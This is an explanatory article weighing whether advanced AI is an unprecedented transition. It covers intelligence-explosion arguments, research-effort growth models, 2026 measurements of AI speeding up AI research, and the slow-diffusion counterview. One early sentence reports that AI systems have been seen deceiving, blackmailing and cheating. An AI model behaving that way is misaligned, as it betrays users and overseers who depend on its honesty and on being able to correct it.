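# Is the arrival of advanced AI a transition humanity has never faced, and how can preparedness for it be assessed?

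## What is meant by a transition humanity has never faced

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies expect that within years or decades machines will match people at most intellectual work and then exceed them. They often add that this transition will be unlike anything in human history.

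The statement that advanced AI is a transition humanity has never faced can express several claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. It may mean that society will change faster than it ever has, that more is at stake than before, that some choices will be permanent, or that people will for the first time live alongside something more capable than themselves.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

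Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, but definitions differ on how capable it must be. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind sort systems into levels from zero (no AI) to five (better than everyone). A "competent" AGI, at level two, outperforms at least half of skilled adults. The research group Convergence Analysis notes that the DeepMind team thought rapid social change might begin at about that level, well before AI outperforms every human.

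Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual field. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the term "powerful AI", which exceeds most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and overlaps with superintelligence. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

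An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, but a company could make as many copies of an AI that does research as its computers allowed, and the copies could then work on a better successor.

The AI systems at the centre of the debate in late 2026 are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the best models in early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that demand reasoning, but two years later they outscored experts with doctorates. By January 2026, Amodei reported, models had begun to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, and some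 of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding over to AI. Newer models do more of this mathematical work and coding. AI systems also remain hard to control, and Amodei lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen.

### How the idea developed

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them at some stage to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism by which machines could surpass people in 1959 and returned to it a few years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities,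 so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without people, but it does not settle the pace, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a phrase the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the twentieth century ended. None did, which counts against his timing but leaves the mechanism he proposed untested.

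In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that many planets might share. Life arises, intelligence evolves, and science gives a species the power to save and to take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations limit what they do with that power and pass safely through what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. These civilisations are imaginary, so they give no basis for estimating a survival rate.

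Two of the dangers that Sagan listed for Earth were properly understood only roughly four decades or more after the inventions behind them. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, and scientists discovered in 1974 that these chemicals attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and by Sagan's account no one understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan did not list AI, but he inferred that other dangers of humanity's own making probably still awaited discovery.

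In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts three "great transitions" that sped up humanity's accumulation of power and shaped everything that followed: the Agricultural Revolution about 10,000 years ago, the Scientific Revolution about 400 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution soon after. He holds that another, at least as significant, began with the first atomic bomb. *How to avoid extinction*, a review of the book (Raines, 2020), dates its start to 16 July 1945, the day of the Trinity test in New Mexico. Ord calls the era that began then "the precipice". In his view, humanity has since threatened its own future more than nature has, while its wisdom has lagged behind its power.

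The starting date of 1945 is approximate. The few bombs that existed that year could not have ended the species. Thermonuclear weapons came six years later, and a single one could hold more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. Ord writes only that humanity had reached a threshold where it might be able to destroy itself. He counts AI, along with biotechnology, among the newer risks that may prove much greater than nuclear war.

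Writers on AI policy use the term "transformative AI" to describe the technology by its effect on society. One widely repeated definition, included in the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, requires a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other definitions in the same survey range from smaller reorganisations of industry to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". One of the more specific requires AI to do most of the world's full-time jobs or account for over half of the world's wages.

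Whether AI would be a transition humanity has never faced depends partly on these definitions. If AI turns out to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, humanity has already faced a transition of that size. Only the words "more significant than" allow for one without precedent. Some definitions also include irreversibility. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in 2019 wording quoted by analysts at Convergence Analysis, require the potential for "practically irreversible change", and the analysts' own definition describes AI that causes significant, irreversible changes across society. A reader who agrees that transformative AI in this sense is coming has therefore already accepted that its effects will be permanent.

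Amodei's essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how the aliens survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had the answer, because he believes humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In an ordinary rite of passage, elders who have already gone through it can guide the young. In practice, "never faced" can fairly be taken to mean that humanity has no such elders for this transition. Amodei sees the technology from close up and also sells it, so his testimony is informed but hardly disinterested. He allows that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines.

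### Four premises

The premise about speed is that technology and society will change far faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. According to Ord, the Scientific Revolution already brought change fast enough for people to see its effects within their own lifetimes. To be unprecedented, an AI transition would have to outpace the last two centuries, which is a much harder test than outpacing the average of the past ten thousand years.

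A second premise is about the stakes, meaning how much better or worse the future could turn out. Ord argues that because Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, whatever destroys humanity's long-term potential destroys far more than the lives of one generation. The stakes can be high even when change is slow, since a danger that grew over two centuries could still end in extinction.

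Enormous stakes do not make an event irreversible. Ord confines his book to risks that allow no second chances, so he sets aside new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", because humanity could recover from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a wider class of decisions. Their term "grand challenges" covers developments that force a consequential choice that is hard to take back, such as new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and the legal rights of digital beings. When people cannot correct a mistake, the usual method of trying something and adjusting it no longer works.

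The remaining premise is that people will share the world with agents more capable than themselves. An agent here is a system that pursues goals and acts on its own, rather than a tool that someone must operate. Amodei asks readers to picture a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, who take ten actions for every one the rest of the world can take. Living alongside such a country would be unfamiliar even if it were friendly.

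AI could transform society without this premise coming true. Analysts at Convergence Analysis describe several scenarios that don't require high-level AGI. In one, AI automates a large fraction of current tasks and causes mass unemployment. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and then holds power indefinitely. In both scenarios, people could still give all the orders. Conversely, machines smarter than any person might arrive in an economy that adopts them slowly.

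If Ord is right about nuclear weapons, they already meet the premises about stakes and irreversibility. AI would therefore be new in its speed, in the presence of more capable agents, or in the combination of all four. A claim that all four premises hold is much more demanding than a claim about any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true. If the premises were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. They are probably not independent, since fast change leaves less time to correct errors and more capable agents could speed up research. The joint probability would then be higher than 24 percent, but at most 70 percent.

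### Never before, and most important ever

The claim that humanity has never faced something is a comparison of the present with the past. It is weaker than the claim that this is the most important time ever, which also requires a comparison with the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase "the hinge of history", meaning a uniquely decisive time, expresses the stronger kind of claim.

The atomic bomb shows that a moment can be unprecedented without being the most important one. In 1945 people acquired a destructive power that no earlier generation had held, and that will remain true even if AI proves the greater danger, as Ord suspects it may. Amodei imagines a species that meets the crises of industrialisation and nuclear weapons first and the challenge of thinking machines last. Each crisis is new when it comes, but he calls the last the hardest. The arrival of AI may also turn out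 not to be the most important moment, if some centuries from now a technology that nobody has yet thought of forces a larger choice.

Sagan calculated that a visitor to Earth at a random moment in its 4.5-billion-year history would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of arriving during the critical few centuries. This shows that the period is rare, but not that it matters more than any other, because an even rarer and more important one may follow.

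The two claims also need different evidence. Historians and economists can examine whether anything like the AI transition has happened before, but the stronger claim compares the present with the future, which nobody can observe. The case for preparation does not depend on the stronger claim, because a serious danger that people can reduce in advance is worth reducing even if a greater one lies ahead.

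### Where the period begins and ends

The transition period begins when AI starts to change how fast society and technology develop, and ends when a new, stable arrangement is in place. Its beginning should in principle be measurable. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent, while the research effort of AI systems grows about 25-fold. The transition begins when AI effort starts to rival human effort, because until then it adds little to the total. Amodei sees an earlier beginning inside his own company, where AI writes much of the code and so already speeds up work on the next generation of AI. Faster work at one company is an early sign, but it does not yet amount to a change in the pace of society.

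The end of the transition is harder for people living through it to recognise, because an arrangement that has lasted ten years may still fail. A stable outcome may also be terrible. Both extinction and the totalitarian state in the Convergence Analysis scenario would end the transition.

Authors who seem to disagree about the length of the period are often measuring different things. Sagan meant a few centuries centred on the year in which his reader opened the book, and Ord writes of a test over the next few centuries, because both count every technology with which humanity could ruin itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade is the length of a burst of technological progress. Amodei is estimating when powerful AI will be invented, which he thinks could be in one or two years or considerably later.

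Social change lags behind invention. Analysts at Convergence Analysis describe the steps between them: a company trains a model, tests it and releases it, other firms build products on it, and working habits gradually change. They think the delay may be short, especially if the AI consists of agents that act without waiting for anyone to adopt them. Amodei's forecasts also include a delay. He suspects that powerful AI will exist in much less than five years, but he allows up to five for the disruption of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, because firms take time to change how they work.

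## The argument that AI will compress a century of change into a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by MacAskill and Moorhouse in March 2025, makes the most detailed case for the premise about speed, with its argument for a century of progress in under a decade. That decade starts only soon after parity, the point at which all AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers together. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades.

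### How fast research effort could grow

The effective number of human researchers grows by at most about 4 percent a year, and population growth ultimately limits that rate. To compare AI with people, MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match the combined contribution of all the world's AI systems.

Their estimate of 25-fold annual growth multiplies two trends. Running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) at the end of 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. A company that used both gains to run more copies of a model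 could run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many after a year.

Once AI effort equals human effort, the total soon grows about as fast as AI effort does. Suppose people and AI each contribute 100 units. A year later people contribute 104 and AI 2,500, so the total has risen 13-fold. The next year it rises about 24-fold, because almost all of it now comes from AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Compound growth is easier to compare using doubling times. At these rates, AI effort doubles in under three months and human effort in about 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as fast. The rest of the argument would hold even if the gap were much smaller.

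The argument is weaker where it assumes that these trends will continue all the way to parity. If a system cannot choose a good research question, running a hundred copies of it may not help. The paper accepts that people may disagree about whether research effort grows in line with the number of copies, but suggests that its figure may be too low, because a company could also use the gains to run smarter models. As evidence that parity may be near, it cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that the length of machine-learning task that leading models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. A naive extrapolation suggested that models would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. The paper also concedes that such tests use self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas working researchers must choose between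 directions and often wait days for a result.

Later estimates give little sign that the underlying trends have weakened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold. These figures measure slightly different things from MacAskill and Moorhouse's, which cover the cost and computing power of running models.

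### From research effort to technology

Doubling the amount of research less than doubles progress, for two reasons. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work, which economists call "fishing out". Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes".

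MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics. A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated research effort, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Its value of 2.4 follows estimates for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort therefore produces growth about one-fifth as fast.

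If effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With human effort growing 4 percent a year, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology eventually grows 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. A "century" of progress in the model is a hundred years of growth at that rate, which makes technology about three and a half times as productive.

To fit the century into a decade, technology has to improve at ten times the usual rate, or 12.5 percent a year. The authors derive the necessary research effort as follows:

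- Raising the growth rate tenfold at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort.
- Keeping it there takes effort that grows ten times as fast as usual, because ideas are now running out ten times as fast. That means 40 percent a year, and 1.4^10 is about 29.
- Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 620-fold over the decade.

This is the source of the paper's figure of "600 or more", which is separate from the earlier comparison of growth rates. The figure is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. The sudden jump at the start is a simplifying assumption. By the paper's calculation, a steady climb would require effort to double roughly every year, which comes to about 1,000-fold. If the 40 percent compounds continuously instead of once a year, the same steps give nearly 1,200-fold.

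| Case | Growth in research effort per year | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 4 percent | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | about 90 to 100 percent | 600- to 1,000-fold |
| Needed with an allowance for physical limits | about 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative case after parity | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive case after parity | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

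In the conservative case, AI reaches parity just as shortages of electric power stop companies from training larger models. Algorithms still become 10,000 times more efficient over the decade, and the computing power for running models grows 1,000-fold. The authors calculate that this would bring more than three hundred years of progress. The model already includes strong diminishing returns, since more than 10,000 times the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade produces only about three times as much progress.

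### Experiments, equipment and physical labour

The equation represents research as thinking, but chemists also need laboratories, and drug trials have to wait for patients to respond. If experiments and equipment do not grow along with AI effort, they will increasingly limit progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical work and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. The weights come from data showing that labour accounts for about 70 percent of research and development spending. If the physical part does not grow, the initial jump has to be about 80-fold and the later growth about 57 percent a year. Together these give an increase of roughly 7,400-fold, which they raise to 10,000-fold to be cautious. The increase in their conservative case is still a thousand times larger than that.

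That version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, the authors try a harsher assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Some experiments can only happen one after another, so additional researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do. Under this assumption, the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and a tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 15 percent a year. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort produces 19.6 percent. The authors admit that the case is then no longer clear, especially since this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how far thought can replace experiment than on whether AI effort grows 5-fold or 25-fold a year.

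Proponents have several replies. Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas such as computational biology could advance enough to make up for fields that make no progress. AI systems doing research could also spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and could extract more from existing data. They could be expert in many sciences at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

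The reply about averages defends the claim but changes its meaning, because the world could average a century of progress in a decade with no progress in medicine at all. People would notice such a decade much less than one that also brought a century of new drugs, engines and weapons. The argument about better experiments is stronger because it applies to the fields where the objection is most serious, but nobody has yet shown how much time better design would save.

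The authors expect robots to do the physical labour. They estimate that a robot costing $100,000 could work about five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, and pay for itself in less than six months. Robot factories could then expand without waiting for workers. Such robots do not exist yet, and the authors compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect a gradual start, because people would have to build the first capable robots.

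Bottlenecks may also delay change without preventing it. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* expresses doubt that AI will transform the world within a few years, but says it could do so within 50. Delay matters a great deal to the premise about speed, because a century of progress spread over forty years would be only two and a half times the normal pace. Inventions also take time to spread into use, which would further slow the effect on daily life.

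### Why uneven acceleration is the worry

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine what such a decade might feel like if everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

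If a century of events were compressed into a decade, the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would begin in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have less than an hour to dissuade his captain, who wrongly believed that war had broken out, from launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if U.S. officials had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

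If everything accelerated equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, the same history would play out faster. The danger is that technology would speed up while human deliberation would not. Another way to picture this is that technology changes at its historical rate, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

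The figure of 31 hours is best read as an illustration. In the real crisis, much of the time went to politicians thinking and ships crossing the sea, and faster research alone would not shorten either. More likely, crises would arrive more often and involve weapons that nobody yet understood, while the same few officials tried to deal with all of them. AI advisers might help, but people would still need time to read the advice and decide whether to trust it.

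### The software feedback loop

AI systems could cause an intelligence explosion without more computer chips if they kept improving the algorithms they run on. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. In their scenarios for the coming decade, algorithms each year become twice as efficient without the loop and eight times as efficient with it.

Most technologies help to improve themselves a little without causing explosive progress. The Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, saved its own engineers time as they designed the next model, but the benefit faded almost at once. The gains from automating AI research could also fade if the first automated researchers doubled the performance of their successors, but those successors managed only a 1.5-fold improvement and the next generation even less. For rapid progress to continue, each doubling of research input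 has to at least double performance, and keep doing so many times over. Second Thoughts compares thresholds of this kind to the spread of a virus, which dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others on average and spreads through a population if each infects 1.1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI would meet the condition. They also see plenty of room for improvement, because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. The century-in-a-decade argument does not depend on the loop, because the conservative case leaves it out. The loop mainly affects how soon AI reaches parity and how far it then surpasses it.

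Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more exactly using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. They multiply three of these: the long-run effect of research effort on algorithm quality, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithm quality on AI capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when companies add no people or chips. If it is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if it is below 1, growth gradually fades. In this model, the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow need not happen, because ideas may become too hard to find or the loop may run into a bottleneck.

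The product can also rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing needed for that step, training becomes only twice as efficient. The economists call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in choosing a new model design.

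Experiments are another possible limit, because testing a new idea in AI research takes computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. Their 2026 paper with Cunningham describes those results as inconclusive.

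Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. If so, AI could advance quickly in coding and mathematics without bringing a century of progress in everything else.

### Evidence from 2026

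If AI is starting to speed up AI research, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it. A common yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, well under the seven months that MacAskill and Moorhouse had cited. But by May the best models had reached the limit of the test, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. A long horizon also does not show that research is moving faster, because research includes steps that the tasks leave out.

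Anthropic's Claude models led 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in March 2026 and 26 percent in August, according to ratings Anthropic made using its own models. In the work Claude leads, people supervise only the general direction, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Both figures show how much researchers rely on AI, but research could still move at its old pace if people remained the bottleneck for the hardest parts.

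In a more direct test, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a picture consistent with this result. It likens an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cites several observers who think that agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. If so, early gains from AI could slow once the easy improvements run out, unless newer models can make the harder ones.

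The best evidence so far on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

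In September Anthropic had not yet reported a sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR reached its higher figure by including models that Anthropic had not released. Its result also exceeds some specialists' expectations. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

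The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Outsiders cannot check the work fully because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

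In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is what one would expect if people finish individual tasks much faster but still wait for experiments and for one another. A doubling at one company, on well-defined tasks, is also much less than a tenfold acceleration across all of technology. In interviews reported in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, AI researchers had estimated that automation could speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Anthropic has reached about the bottom of that range while people still direct most of the work.

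Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the acceleration could sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents was about 9 percent, and thought it was rising. But the 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it may share the weaknesses of Anthropic's polls.

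The technologist Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In September, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Citing OpenAI's data, he argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that, because of diminishing returns, further progress would take exponentially more computing power and money, and he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's assessment has since undercut that last point, at least for Anthropic, although someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change of pace. His other arguments stand. On the opposite side, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models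 went from unreliable arithmetic to solving major open problems within about three years.

It is unclear from the public data whether the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong or 10 times as strong. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15 percent threshold call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

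## The view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

AI companies could greatly speed up their own research while hospitals, courts and factories keep working much as they do now. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases its argument on this difference in pace. It is the best-known case for a slow transition, and they are expanding it into a book.

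Proponents of this view call AI "normal" because they think it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to find uses across most of the economy. They still expect its effects to be large. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, the stakes are high, but the premise that AI will spread quickly is false, and humanity has already lived through transitions of the same kind.

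The argument starts by distinguishing the development of AI from its use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. People can intervene at many points along that chain, so Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the pace of research than about what happens when organisations put AI to work.

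### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Studies of earlier technologies usually separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor adapt this scheme to AI, using four stages, the last two of which make up diffusion. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software engineering, where AI spread early.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
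| Invention | Researchers improve models | Large language models | Some abilities may improve only through real-world feedback |
| Application | Companies turn models into products | Coding agents | Unreliable results, and the work of fitting AI into existing systems |
| Adoption | People learn to use the products | Programmers replace casual prompting with more careful methods | Learning curves and habits |
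| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Regulation, and changes that many parties must agree on |

A better model does not automatically make a useful product. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that testing a model does not show whether products based on it are useful. One reason is that a test score can hide how reliable an AI agent is. An agent that scores 70 percent might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a company could safely hand those tasks over. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these cases.

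The team therefore measured reliability separately, checking whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, recognised their own mistakes and failed in ways that people could repair. Among models released over about two years by three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan expects it to take decades and thinks it has not really begun, even in software engineering. Habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions may not change at all. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

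This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor expect no single critical period. In *At a glance*, they summarize their essay *AGI is not a milestone* as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. On this view, the day a company announces AGI would be much like the day before, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory.

In his 2026 talk, Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none implies any other. An AI that "built its own successor" might only have tried many small adjustments and kept those that worked. Even a brilliant AI scientist would have to wait for clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. But he thinks self-improvement could bring large gains in qualities that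 are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency.

His group has begun to test how much of the research process AI can do. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have solved but whose solution is not yet published, so the agents cannot look up the answer and the researchers can judge the result. In August 2026 the group reported that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This finding is based on two case studies of that summer's models, so it is preliminary and gives little indication of what later models will be able to do.

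Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled. That speedup doesn't refute the thesis, which allows for rapid gains in capability, but it does bring the world closer to the recursive self-improvement that would make Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it.

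### Factories and the electric motor

The chief precedent cited for this view is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Yet in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines provided around 80 percent.

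Electricity's share of factory power passed 50 percent by 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, as David and Wright (1999) show in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Devine puts the share at 78 percent in 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. These figures fit well with Narayanan's statement that reorganising factories took 40 years.

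The delay had a lot to do with factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts and gears carried the power to each machine. Many owners added electric motors to this arrangement, each driving a shaft for a group of machines, and gained little. The large gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

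David and Wright explain that firms had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked. Several other things also had to change first:

- The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914–1917, partly because political changes freed the utilities from regulation by town governments.
- Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to use labour efficiently.
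- Good conditions for investment in the 1920s made it easier to pay for entirely new plants.

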